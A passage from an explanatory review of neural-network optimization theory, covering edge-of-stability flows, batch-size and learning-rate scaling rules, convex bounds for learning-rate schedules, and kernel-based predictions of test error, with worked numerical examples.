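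They tested the central flow on six architectures. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer classified CIFAR-10 images, and an LSTM, a Transformer and a Mamba model learned to sort sequences. They trained each with squared error and with cross-entropy, using gradient descent and two versions of RMSProp, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes. In most cases the central flow stayed close to the real weights, while gradient flow drifted away. In one Vision Transformer run, one direction reached the threshold around step 2,900 and a second around step 3,600. The oscillations looked erratic, but the central flow correctly predicted their variance in each direction.

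The match gets worse in several situations:

- at larger learning rates;
- in networks with ReLUs or other components that have kinks, where the third derivatives in the theory do not always exist;
- after very large spikes in the slopes;
- with cross-entropy loss, which produces more of these spikes and makes higher derivatives matter more.

At very high learning rates, real training sometimes diverges partway through, but the central flow never does. The flow therefore doesn't help find the largest usable learning rate, which is what an engineer would most like to know. It also takes far more computation than training itself, because it requires computing the top curvatures and their slopes repeatedly. Cohen and colleagues present it as a tool for understanding optimizers, and could run it only on small networks.

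It offers a simple account of how the learning rate affects full-batch training. A higher learning rate moves the weights along the path faster, and it also changes the path by lowering the ceiling on the sharpness.

### Adaptive optimizers and small batches

Most large networks are trained with neither plain gradient descent nor full batches. RMSProp divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent slopes, so that parameters with small slopes still move. Its stability depends on the curvature after this rescaling, called the *effective sharpness*. When the rescaling includes η, the stability threshold is 2. RMSProp reaches this threshold even on a quadratic loss, because the steps grow as the slopes shrink near the minimum.

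In the central flow, the penalty on sharpness makes the loss fall more slowly for gradient descent than it would under gradient flow from the same point, but it speeds up RMSProp over the long run. When Cohen and colleagues switched off the penalty in the RMSProp flow, the weights moved into sharper regions, where the optimizer took smaller steps and made slower progress.

There is still no comparable formula for small batches. In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness under SGD did not always settle at a fixed value, and it was lower for smaller batches, where the gradient noise is larger. SGD does have something like an edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues found that its steps sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the expected training loss, whereas smaller steps from the same point would have lowered it consistently. Andreyev and Beneventano have since proposed an "edge of stochastic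 stability" for SGD, and in 2026 they and others extended it to SGD with momentum. Cohen and colleagues consider it an open question whether SGD oscillates around any smooth path.

Islamov and colleagues extended the edge-of-stability picture to non-Euclidean gradient descent in 2026. Non-Euclidean gradient descent measures the length of a step by something other than ordinary distance, so a different direction can be steepest.

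### Rod flow and the edge coupling

In February 2026, Regis and Chewi proposed a different smooth model. It tracks the midpoint between two consecutive positions of the weights, and half the difference between them. In the one-parameter example, w jumps between 3.16 and −3.16, but the midpoint stays at 0 and the half-difference keeps a length of 3.16. They call the model *rod flow* because they picture the two positions as the ends of a rod. The length of the rod follows its own equation, so the model does not need to assume the plateau at 2/η. In May, *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extended the idea to Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers, which combines RMSProp with momentum.

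A month later, Marion's *Edge Flow* (2026) compared several such models and found a serious fault in rod flow, which let the sharpness drift well past the threshold of 2/η and behaved just like gradient flow. Marion's own model, edge flow, reproduced the overshoot and damped oscillation of the sharpness around 2/η.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, later explained what went wrong. The original rod mixed two kinds of motion, the steady drift downhill and the back-and-forth swing. The mixture changes smoothly when one is much larger than the other, but not when they are about equal, as they are at the onset of the edge of stability. The new version tracks only the swing.

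The model also needed a correction for rounding. Before the threshold, its equations make the swing shrink towards zero, so it would take a long time to grow back. In practice, rounding the weights to 32 bits keeps disturbing them, by roughly 10⁻⁸ in these experiments, so the swing never gets that small. Regis and Chewi added a lower limit on the swing to imitate this, and the model then got the timing of the onset right.

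They derive both flows from a single function of two points, the *edge coupling*, which Litman had introduced earlier in 2026:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η).

The slopes of this function are all zero exactly when the pair is either two copies of a point where gradient descent stays still or two points that it alternates between forever. The points ±3.16 are a pair of the second kind. The slope of the loss at 3.16 is about 126.5, and the distance between the points divided by η is 6.32/0.05, also about 126.5, so the two terms cancel.

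Rod flow moves downhill on the edge coupling in the midpoint and uphill in the half-difference. Averaging rod flow over the cycles of self-stabilization gives central flow. Regis and Chewi checked this on a network with two directions at the threshold. At any moment the rod points in a single direction, while central flow describes oscillation in both. As they averaged the rod over more steps, a normalized distance between the two fell from 0.69 for a single step to 0.06 for 250 steps.

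In a comparison of five smooth models of gradient descent on three small networks, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, all five models kept the sharpness at or around 2/η and stayed more than ten times closer to the real weights than gradient flow did. Rod flow was three to four times closer than the next best model on the fully connected and convolutional networks, while central flow was slightly ahead on the Vision Transformer. The error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the 2/η threshold and doubled when a third did. These are short-range forecasts, because each model started from the real weights 500 or 1,000 steps before the sharpness reached 2/η and ran for at most 3,000 steps afterward.

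The same paper derives the first central flows for momentum and Adam. On a fully connected network trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights, rod flow and central flow both held the rescaled sharpness at the correct value.

### Why does sharpness rise at all?

All of these models take progressive sharpening as given. They measure α on the network and do not explain why it is positive.

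A very small linear network shows the reason. Suppose f(x) = abx, with the single example x = 1, the desired output 1 and the loss ½(ab − 1)². Starting from a = b = 0.8, training raises both weights to 1, and the sharpness rises from 0.92 to 2. The output has to grow, so both weights grow, and each weight multiplies the effect of a change in the other. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have proved progressive sharpening for deep linear networks, but that a quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear networks is still missing. For example, nobody can yet calculate that the VGG classifier's sharpness would peak near 2,200 rather than 200. Without such a calculation, we can't predict when a given learning rate will bring a network to the edge of stability.

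### Does low sharpness improve generalization?

Many researchers believe that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones. Damian and colleagues cite earlier studies that associated both lower sharpness and higher learning rates with better generalization. In their own full-batch experiment, networks trained at higher learning rates again generalized better. They suggest this may be because a higher learning rate forces the sharpness down.

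The central flow strengthens part of this argument. If the learning rate affects the path only through the ceiling on sharpness, then the ceiling must cause any difference between two full-batch runs that have made the same progress. But the ceiling changes the whole path, and the network may learn different features along the way, so a flat final network is not necessarily better because it is flat. Cohen and colleagues say their theory does not explain how the sharpness penalty affects what a network learns.

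Sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalizes, because networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. For example, the weights a = b = 1 and the weights a = 10, b = 0.1 both give the function abx, so they have the same test error, but the sharpness is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. One can rescale the layers of a ReLU network in the same way. Sharpness could still be a useful indicator of generalization among trained networks if training rarely ends at such lopsided weights.

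The 2021 paper on the edge of stability explicitly makes no claim that sharpness is related to generalization. The central-flow paper does not address the question because the best results on new data usually also require small batches, which its theory does not cover.

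## Predicting the effect of batch size and learning-rate schedule

When SGD uses a constant learning rate, the gradient noise from small batches keeps the weights moving around a minimum, so the loss stays above its lowest value. A quadratic loss with noisy gradients is enough to calculate the size of this gap.

### The noisy quadratic model

Take the loss ½hx², with curvature h. Suppose the slope on a single example is the true slope hx plus random noise with variance s². Averaging over a batch of B examples cuts the variance to s²/B. One step then turns x into

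(1 − ηh)x − η · noise.

The first term shrinks x, as it does without noise, and the second adds fresh variance. The variance V of x therefore changes at every step according to

V ← (1 − ηh)²V + η²s²/B.

It stops changing when the shrinking removes as much variance as the noise adds, which happens at V = ηs²/(Bh(2 − ηh)). The average loss at that point is ½hV, or

leftover loss = ηs²/(2B(2 − ηh)).

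When ηh is small, this is about ηs²/(4B), so it depends on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio. This is the basis of the *linear scaling rule* for SGD, that the learning rate should grow in proportion to the batch size. Progress per example also stays roughly the same, because a batch k times larger means 1/k as many steps, each k times longer.

The table applies the rule to a loss with h = 1 and s² = 4, training on 320 examples each time.

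| Batch size | Learning rate | Steps | Average distance left to the minimum | Leftover loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 32 | 3.4% | 0.0105 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 16 | 2.8% | 0.0111 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 8 | 1.7% | 0.0125 |
| 160 | 1.6 | 2 | 36% | 0.05 |

The rule works until ηh gets close to 2, the stability threshold for a quadratic. In a network, the sharpest directions reach that threshold first, while the flat ones determine how long training takes.

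*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) explains another derivation, which doesn't need a quadratic loss. It approximates SGD by a continuous random process in which the noise depends only on η/B. Two runs with the same ratio then have the same expected loss after the same number of examples.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, used the quadratic version, with many directions of different curvature, to compare optimizers. At small learning rates, momentum with coefficient β acts like plain SGD with a learning rate of η/(1 − β), and it raises the leftover loss by about the same factor, which is 10 for β = 0.9. Momentum should therefore help at large batch sizes but not at small ones, where noise limits progress, as experimenters already knew. The model also predicted that optimizers that rescale the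 step by curvature would keep benefiting from larger batches beyond the size at which momentum stops benefiting. Zhang and colleagues then confirmed this in large experiments with two such optimizers, Adam and K-FAC. Simulating the model takes seconds, while measuring these effects on real networks can take a lot of compute.

### The square-root rule for Adam

Because Adam divides by the typical size of recent slopes, noise included, its average step depends on the batch size B as well as the learning rate η. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the noise on a single example has a standard deviation of 100. A batch of 100 reduces the noise to 10, so Adam divides by about 10 and the average step is 0.1η. A batch of 400 reduces the noise to 5, so the average step is 0.2η. For the same number of examples, the larger batch takes a quarter as many steps, each twice as long on average, so the weights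 move half as far. Doubling η makes up for this, and in general η should grow with the square root of B.

The random part of the motion gives the same answer. After the division, each step adds a variance of about η². Doubling the learning rate quadruples this variance, so a quarter as many steps add the same total.

This argument assumes that the noise is much larger than the slope. If the slope is larger, Adam in effect divides the slope by itself, so every step has length η whatever the batch size. The learning rate must then grow linearly with B to make up for taking fewer steps. Dang and colleagues studied a one-dimensional noisy quadratic with a related optimizer that uses only the sign of the averaged slope. They found that as the ratio of squared curvature to noise variance rose, the best learning rate went from growing roughly as √B to roughly as B. Real networks have some directions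 where noise dominates and others where the slope dominates, so no single exponent can suit all of them.

Measured exponents are sometimes close to the square-root rule's 0.5. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that a language model's best learning rate grew with batch size B as B^0.558 for batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens (words or word fragments).

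Dang and colleagues ran a much harder test on Muon, an optimizer that makes the update to each weight matrix nearly orthogonal. They tuned a language model at a batch size of 128,000 tokens, then transferred the tuned settings to larger batches under 216 rules. They also tried 648 rules on an image classifier.

- For the images, the best rule was to scale the learning rates with √B.
- For the language model, the best overall rule left the learning rates alone and increased weight decay, the steady shrinking of the weights, in proportion to B.
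- The language model's best rule also depended on the target. At 256,000 and 512,000 tokens it was the square-root rule, but from 1 million tokens on, both of the rules they had derived from theory did worse than changing nothing.

One experiment tested why simple rules fail by raising a language model's batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens partway through training, with the learning rate set by the square-root rule. Some runs kept the small-batch updates in the 768 directions of sharpest curvature, out of about 85 million. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss over the next 8% of training, except near the end of the run, where it made no difference. Keeping the small-batch updates in 768 random directions instead changed the extra loss by at most 3%. The quadratic model therefore explains fairly well why simple rules fail, but it can't supply a better rule without measurements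 of curvature and noise.

The best optimizer can depend on batch size. Dang and colleagues retuned five optimizers at each batch size and found that SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but was third at 2 million, behind Shampoo and Muon.

### The critical batch size

Larger batches let engineers spread the work over more chips and finish in fewer steps, but only up to a point. Consider a single step of SGD from a place with slope g and curvature h. On average it changes the loss by

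−ηg² + ½hη²(g² + s²/B).

With the best choice of η, the loss falls by

(g²/2h) · 1/(1 + (s²/g²)/B).

The first factor is the improvement from a noise-free slope. A batch of s²/g² examples achieves half of it, and a batch ten times larger achieves 91%. Sam McCandlish and colleagues worked out the version for many parameters in 2018 and called the ratio of noise to squared slope the *gradient noise scale*. If the ratio stays constant during training, the number of steps T and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss satisfy

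(T/Tmin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1,

where Tmin is the number of steps with enormous batches and Emin the number of examples with tiny ones. The *critical batch size* is Emin/Tmin. Suppose it is 1,000.

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 1.25 | 5 |

Going from 1,000 to 4,000 thus saves 37.5% of the steps but requires two and a half times as much data.

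The formula gave engineers a clear way to think about the trade-off, and the technical report on GPT-3 mentions the noise scale. However, the formula is a poor guide to current language models. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out that it implies a batch size of one makes the best use of a fixed amount of data. In experiments with AdamW, the best batch size is much larger and grows with the amount of data.

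In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) questioned the noise scale because the usual estimate assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in every direction, and neither assumption holds for language models. They measured the critical batch size directly on open language models, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo. From each of many checkpoints, they started several runs with different batch sizes, scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, and trained on 2 billion more tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses at smaller sizes. This differs from McCandlish's definition, under which training at the critical batch size doubles the data needed.

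The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The curve was similar for both model sizes. The gradient noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller than the critical batch size, and for the larger model it also followed a different trend.

Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model, doubling the batch size twice as the critical batch size grew. This run reached a slightly lower loss than the original in 43% fewer steps. That is good evidence for the measured curve, although the tolerance of 0.01 was arbitrary.

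Longer runs can also use larger batches. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens n, and cites an earlier fit of 22.91·n^0.47 for a model with 302 million parameters. This fit gives a critical batch of about 390,000 tokens for a run on 1 billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run on 152 billion. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses this law to set batch sizes, with a 20% safety margin, in experiments over that whole range.

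Schaipp predicts the batch size that gives the lowest loss on a fixed number of tokens, n, using a formula that expresses the loss as a sum of separate power laws in model size, batch size B and number of steps T. The formula's form comes from a theoretical bound in which the batch-size and step terms fall as 1/√B and 1/√T. With the bound's own exponents, the best batch grows as n^0.5. With fitted exponents, it is 0.667·n^0.566 tokens, very close to a law that other researchers had fitted directly to a full sweep of batch sizes. Schaipp needed only 28% of the training runs to get nearly the same result. However, the fit also implied that the loss could fall to about zero, which is impossible for text. Published laws also disagree. For 100 billion tokens, Schaipp's gives a best batch of about 1.1 million tokens, while one that Schaipp derives from DeepSeek's published fits gives 3.2 million.

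Since the noise depends on η/B, engineers can reduce it late in training either by raising the batch size or by lowering the learning rate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) predicted on this basis that the two methods would perform about equally well, and found that they did in the experiments reported in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*

### A bound for learning-rate schedules

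Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, either along half a cosine wave or by holding it constant and then reducing it to zero in a final *cooldown*. Both schedules came from experiments. The theory that now describes them best was developed for *convex* losses, where a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph.

Let w be the weights, w* the best weights, D the distance between them at the start, and G the typical length of the list of slopes g. A step of −ηg changes the squared distance to w* by

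−2η g·(w − w*) + η²G².

On a convex loss, g·(w − w*) is on average at least as large as the excess loss, L(w) − L(w*). Every step with a high loss must therefore bring the weights closer to w*, apart from the η²G² that each step adds. Since the squared distance starts at D² and can't fall below zero, adding up T steps gives

average excess loss ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

The same bound holds for the loss at the average of the weights over training, because the loss is convex. The first term accounts for moving too slowly and the second for taking steps that are too large. The two terms are equal at η = D/(G√T), where the bound is DG/√T. With D = G = 1 and T = 10,000, the best learning rate is 0.01 and the bound is 0.01. A learning rate four times too large or too small raises the bound to about 0.021.

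Engineers normally use the last weights rather than the average. In 2023 Defazio and colleagues proved a bound for the last weights under any schedule. It has an extra term that sums each step's learning rate divided by the total learning rate still to come. At a constant rate this sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows with the logarithm of T. Most of it comes from the end of the run, when too few steps remain to average out the latest noise. If the learning rate falls to zero, those last steps are small and the logarithm disappears.

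*Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) gives formulas for several schedules. The values below are for D = G = 1 and T = 10,000.

| Schedule | Best peak learning rate | Bound for the last weights |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0033 | 0.0303 |
| Constant for 80% of the run, then linear cooldown | 0.0051 | 0.0216 |
| Cosine down to zero | 0.0097 | 0.0206 |
| Linear down to zero | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |

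A cooldown over the last fifth of the run thus gives most of the benefit of a decay over the whole run.

### Comparison with real training runs

*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) plots this bound at every step, with D and G set to 1, next to the measured loss of a language model with 210 million parameters. The shapes are very similar. In both plots, the curve for the cosine schedule is smooth, while the curve for the constant schedule stays higher until the cooldown begins, then drops suddenly to about the same final value. The bound also matches earlier experiments on the best learning rate, which is about twice as high for cosine as for constant-then-cooldown and falls as 1/√T for longer runs.

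The curves were known before anyone compared them with the bound, so the comparison tested the bound only against existing results. Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to choose learning rates for new runs in two experiments.

The learning rate was tuned for a run of 50,000 steps, which was then extended to 100,000 or 200,000. According to the bound, the old rate is too high for the longer runs. After the first 40,000 steps, it should drop to 0.525 times its original value if the run doubles in length, and to 0.375 times if it quadruples. In models with 124 and 210 million parameters, this lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate. Training longer to get the same improvement would have taken about 6% more steps for the shorter extension and 7.25% more for the longer one.

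According to the bound, switching from a schedule with a 20% cooldown to linear decay over the whole run multiplies the best learning rate by e^0.7, or about 2. A sweep over learning rates confirmed this factor almost exactly. The final loss was 2.9535 with linear decay and 2.9660 with the 20% cooldown.

The gains are small, but they cost nothing beyond a calculation, since D and G cancel out of both answers.

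Bu, Xu and Mao predicted actual losses by estimating the unknown constants from data. They fitted the bound to half of a run's steps and predicted the rest, for an image classifier and a small language model, with several optimizers and schedules. The predictions explained at least 95% of the variance in every case. They also tuned a learning rate on a language model with 0.1 billion parameters and scaled it by 1/√T. The loss was then linear in 1/√T, and the fitted line extrapolated to runs about 80 times longer. The same tuned constant also worked for a model with 7 billion parameters.

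The exponent of one half is less certain than this suggests. Bu, Xu and Mao report that other researchers have measured exponents from 0.125 to 0.70 for how the best learning rate falls with the length of training, and that some laws leave out the length.

Engineers have begun to build new schedules on the same theory. The best peak rate for constant-then-cooldown depends on the length of the run, so it can't be chosen until the length is known. *WSqD* (2026) therefore replaces the constant phase with one in which the rate falls as one over the square root of the step number. In theory the best overall scale for this schedule doesn't depend on the length of the run, and in experiments it hardly changed with length. Another method, *ScheduleFree+* (2026), uses no schedule. After an initial period, its loss closely follows the 1/√t curve of convex theory, so early losses accurately predicted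 later ones in a run on 500 billion tokens.

In *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, Li, Bu and Xu (2026) derived a convex formula for the loss under any combination of learning rates and batch sizes. They used it to find the best batch size at each step for a given learning-rate schedule, and these varying batch sizes consistently outperformed fixed ones.

### Fitted and partly derived loss curves

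Some researchers fit the loss curve instead of deriving it. In 2025, Luo and colleagues published a *multi-power law*, which combines several power laws to predict the loss under one learning-rate schedule from loss curves measured under others. Its constants have to come from training runs on a similar model and dataset.

Theorists derive *functional scaling laws* by solving a simplified learning problem for SGD under any schedule. The laws give the loss as the sum of what remains to be learned and the accumulated noise. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) uses them to show that the best schedule is a power-law decay unless the stability limit on the learning rate comes into play. In that case, the best schedule holds the rate constant and then lowers it, a shape engineers had already arrived at. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) applies the same laws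 to batch size and shows that SGD with a constant learning rate and a well-chosen batch-size schedule can learn as fast, in terms of scaling, as the best known methods that average the weights.

In 2025, Qiu and colleagues reported a different kind of regularity, called *scaling collapse*. They trained models of different sizes, each with the same number of tokens per parameter, a tuned learning rate and the same shape of schedule. From each model's loss they subtracted a floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach. They then divided the result by its value at the end of training and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves for all the models coincided. If a small model's loss is 0.8 above the floor halfway through training and 0.4 above it at the end, a large model that ends 0.1 above the floor should be 0.2 above it halfway through.

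Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, used convex theory to get a formula for the common curve. At a fraction x of the run, it is proportional to

A + 1/(S(x) + Q) + R·s(x),

where s(x) is the learning rate relative to its peak, S(x) is the total of s up to that point, and A, Q and R are fitted constants. The middle term corresponds to D²/(2ηT) in the bound and the last one to the noise. They combined the common curve with a power law for the final loss and tested it on MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Using smaller models and the first 3 of the large model's 95 checkpoints, they predicted the remaining checkpoints with an average error of 0.34%, and the final loss to within 0.3%. The large model used about 130 times as much computation as the largest of the small ones.

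The forecast is impressive, but Microsoft had already finished the run, and most of the accuracy at the end comes from a power law that Microsoft had fitted. The percentage errors also make the forecast look somewhat more accurate than it is. Under that power law, training cannot remove about 0.70 of the final loss of roughly 0.80, so an error of 0.3% in the loss is about 2% of the part that training can reduce.

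The collapse doesn't test the 1/√T rule either. Microsoft lowered the peak learning rate as T^−0.573, and another set of runs collapsed well with a peak that fell as 1/T. According to Bu and colleagues, keeping the product of learning rate, weight decay and number of steps the same for all models is enough for the collapse. They also list conditions that make it unreliable, such as models below about 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

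### Why does a convex theory work?

Neural network losses are not convex, and Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain the agreement, though several partial explanations exist.

The proof doesn't require a convex loss, only that the inequality g·(w − w*) ≥ L(w) − L(w*) holds at the weights reached during training. For the network abx with loss ½(ab − 1)², suppose both weights are equal and grow towards 1. At a = b = 0.5, the loss curves downward along this path, so it is not convex there, but the inequality still holds because its left side is 0.375 and its right side is 0.28. At a = b = 0.1, the two sides are 0.18 and 0.49, so the inequality fails. It holds on this path from a = b = 1/3 onward. Other networks could likewise satisfy the inequality for most of training without having a convex loss.

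Experiments on language models also show that the loss becomes closer to convex as training goes on. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters and saved it after every tenth of the run. From each checkpoint they continued training on a convex approximation of the loss, which they got by making the network linear in its parameters, and separately on a simpler quadratic one. They measured how long the predicted drop in loss stayed within 10% of the real drop. After 10% of training, both approximations failed within 0.3% of the run. After 90%, the convex one held for the entire remaining tenth and the quadratic one for at least 8.4% of the run. This helps explain why convex theory predicts the cooldown well, since the cooldown comes at the end, but not why the theory also matches the middle of training, where the convex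 approximation held for only 1% to 2.3% of the run.

This upper bound is fairly tight, which helps explain why it predicts well when the bounds on test error did so badly. Schaipp and colleagues calculated the loss on the worst possible convex problem for a short run, and its curve had the same shape as the bound, including the sudden drop. They saw the drop again on a convex problem with only two parameters. In these cases, the slopes don't shrink to zero as training proceeds, either because the loss has kinks or because the batches are noisy. When they assumed shrinking slopes instead, the sudden drop was no longer clearly visible.

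The theory fails in several known situations:

- *Overfitting.* Bu, Xu and Mao found that it still predicted the training loss of a heavily overfitted network, but not the test loss. Large language models mostly avoid this problem because they see most of their data only once.
- *Choice of optimizer.* The bound applies to SGD, while most of the language models in these comparisons used Adam or AdamW. It can't explain why one optimizer does better than another.
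- *Instability.* The bound assumes that the slopes have a fixed typical size, so a learning rate that is too high only makes the bound worse in proportion. A real run may diverge.
- *The start of training.* The fits become accurate only after an initial period, and nobody can yet calculate how long it lasts.

The last two matter most for warmup. Zhou and colleagues explain warmup using sharpness and the stability threshold for the learning rate. In their language models with 93 and 170 million parameters, sharpness jumped to a very high value after the first step and then fell quickly, the reverse of progressive sharpening. When they cut warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled. They predicted that the warmup length needed would grow in proportion to the peak learning rate. This held for peak rates from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁻⁸, but not at 2⁻⁷.

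## Predicting test error when features stay fixed

The formulas for schedules predict how fast the loss falls during training, but not how well the trained network handles new inputs. For a lazy network, whose internal features barely move, theorists can also calculate the test error, which here means the average squared error on new examples. They replace the network with its tangent at the starting weights, as when abx became (a + b − 1)x, which turns training into a standard problem in statistics.

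### From a tangent to a kernel

Suppose a network takes one step of gradient descent on a single example x₁, with loss ½r², where r is the output minus the desired output. The weights move by −ηr∇f(x₁). To first order, the output on any other input x then changes by

−ηr K(x, x₁), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

K is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how similar two inputs are to the network, where inputs are similar if the same change of weights raises both outputs. For f = abx at a = b = 1, the slopes with respect to a and b are both x, so K(x, x′) = 2xx′. Suppose the training input is x₁ = 1 and the desired output is 1.2, so r = −0.2. With η = 0.1, the formula gives an increase of 0.1 · 0.2 · 4 = 0.08 in the output at x = 2. The actual step increases both weights to 1.02 and raises the output by 0.0808.

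If K stays the same throughout training, gradient descent with small steps on the squared error ends at a known function:

f(x) = f(x; θ₀) + k(x)·(K + δI)⁻¹(y − f₀).

The list k(x) contains the similarities between x and each training example, and the matrix K contains those among the training examples. The labels are y, and f₀ lists the network's starting outputs on the training examples. The *ridge* δ penalizes large changes, and training to the end without a penalty corresponds to δ = 0. Statisticians call this method kernel regression. The network's architecture affects the result only through K and the starting outputs.

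### When training is lazy

The tangent is accurate only if the slopes ∇f hardly change while the outputs change enough to fit the data. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that this depends on the scale of the output, and that almost any model can become lazy, meaning that it fits the data with little change in its slopes. For example, suppose the function α(ab − 1)x starts at a = b = 1, where it outputs zero, and is trained to output 1 at x = 1. With α = 1, both weights have to grow to 1.41, and the slopes grow by 41%. With α = 100, the weights only have to reach 1.005, and the slopes grow by 0.5%.

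In general, training is lazy if the ratio

(distance from outputs to targets) × (curvature of the outputs) / (slope of the outputs)²

is much smaller than 1, with curvature and slope taken with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by α divides this ratio by α, as long as the starting output is near zero.

Simon and colleagues reproduced one of Chizat's experiments by training a network with two inputs and 200 ReLU neurons to imitate a fixed "teacher" network with three neurons. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew a lot and gathered around the teacher's three directions, which is rich training. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

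Width has a similar effect, depending on how one scales the sum over neurons. Suppose the output is a sum of N terms and training has to change it by about 1.

- With a factor of 1/√N in front of the sum, each term only has to change by 1/√N, since N such changes in the same direction add up to √N. At a width of 10,000, that is 1%. Wider networks are therefore lazier.
- With a factor of 1/N, each term has to change by about 1 at any width, so the features keep moving.

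The first factor keeps the initial output at a constant size and follows from the usual rules for setting initial weights. The second shrinks the initial output toward zero as the network widens and is the idea behind μP.

### The learning-curve equations

To predict test error, we split the target function into the kernel's eigenfunctions, or *modes*, patterns that are uncorrelated with one another over the data. Each mode has an eigenvalue λ, and gradient descent learns modes with large eigenvalues first. For inputs on a circle and a kernel that treats all directions alike, the modes are sine and cosine waves.

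Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give the average test error after training on n examples in three steps:

1. Solve n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ for the single unknown κ.
2. Calculate each mode's *learnability*, Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), which is the fraction of the mode that training recovers on average.
3. Insert these into

test error = n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) · (Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + ε²),

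where vᵢ² is the target's power in mode i and ε² is the variance of the noise in the labels.

Suppose a kernel has 10 modes of eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 modes of eigenvalue 0.01, and is fit to 100 training examples with no ridge. Then κ = 0.1, because 10/1.1 + 10/0.11 = 100. The learnability is 0.909 for each large mode and 0.091 for each small one. The prefactor in the test error is 100/(100 − 16.5), or about 1.20. Without noise, a target of power 1 has a test error of about 0.010 if it lies entirely in the large modes and about 0.990 if it lies entirely in the small ones. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. Raising the learnability of the small modes to 0.909 would take about 919 examples.

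More data can increase test error at first. With 10 examples, the test error for the target in the small modes is 1.16, which is higher than with no data, because regression wrongly fits the target with a combination of large modes.

The learnabilities in the example add up to 100, the number of training examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that this holds exactly for any kernel without a ridge, since n training examples can fix only n independent combinations of modes. Improving a kernel for one kind of target therefore makes it worse for others. The rest of their derivation is not rigorous, because it treats the modes as independent Gaussian random variables. Sollich found an equivalent formula in 2001. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan rederived it in 2020 with methods from statistical physics and connected it to the NTK, and Jacot and colleagues obtained a similar result from random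 matrix theory.

To test the equations, Simon, Dickens and colleagues trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 500. The targets were modes on a circle, a hypercube and a sphere, and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Measured learnabilities and test errors agreed well with the predictions in every case. In one experiment they also varied the width, and the predictions still agreed well with the measurements at a width of 20, although the theory assumes infinite width.

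Stopping training after a time τ also has much the same effect as a ridge of n/τ. When τ is small, the term δ/κ dominates the first equation, so κ is about 1/τ regardless of the number of examples. This explains why, as Nakkiran and colleagues observed earlier, networks trained on different amounts of data have nearly the same test error after the same number of steps, until the network with less data has fitted its training set.

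### Learning curves from raw data

The equations require every eigenvalue of the kernel and the target's power in every mode. For photographs, Simon, Dickens and colleagues had to estimate these numerically from a large sample. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of that estimation with a formula. The formula applies to kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, such as the NTK of fully connected networks.

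They first measure the variances γ₁, γ₂ and so on of the data along its principal directions. They then assume that the modes are polynomials in these directions, adjusted so that they would be uncorrelated if the data followed a bell curve. A polynomial of degree a₁ in the first direction, a₂ in the second and so on has the eigenvalue

λ = c · γ₁^a₁ · γ₂^a₂ · …,

where c depends on the kernel and on the total degree. For example, let c be 0.1 for degree 1 and 0.01 for degree 2, and let the variances be 1 and 0.5. The eigenvalues are then 0.1 and 0.05 for the two directions themselves, 0.01 for the square of the first, and 0.005 for their product. Regression with this kernel therefore needs far more examples to learn how the two directions interact than to learn either one alone.

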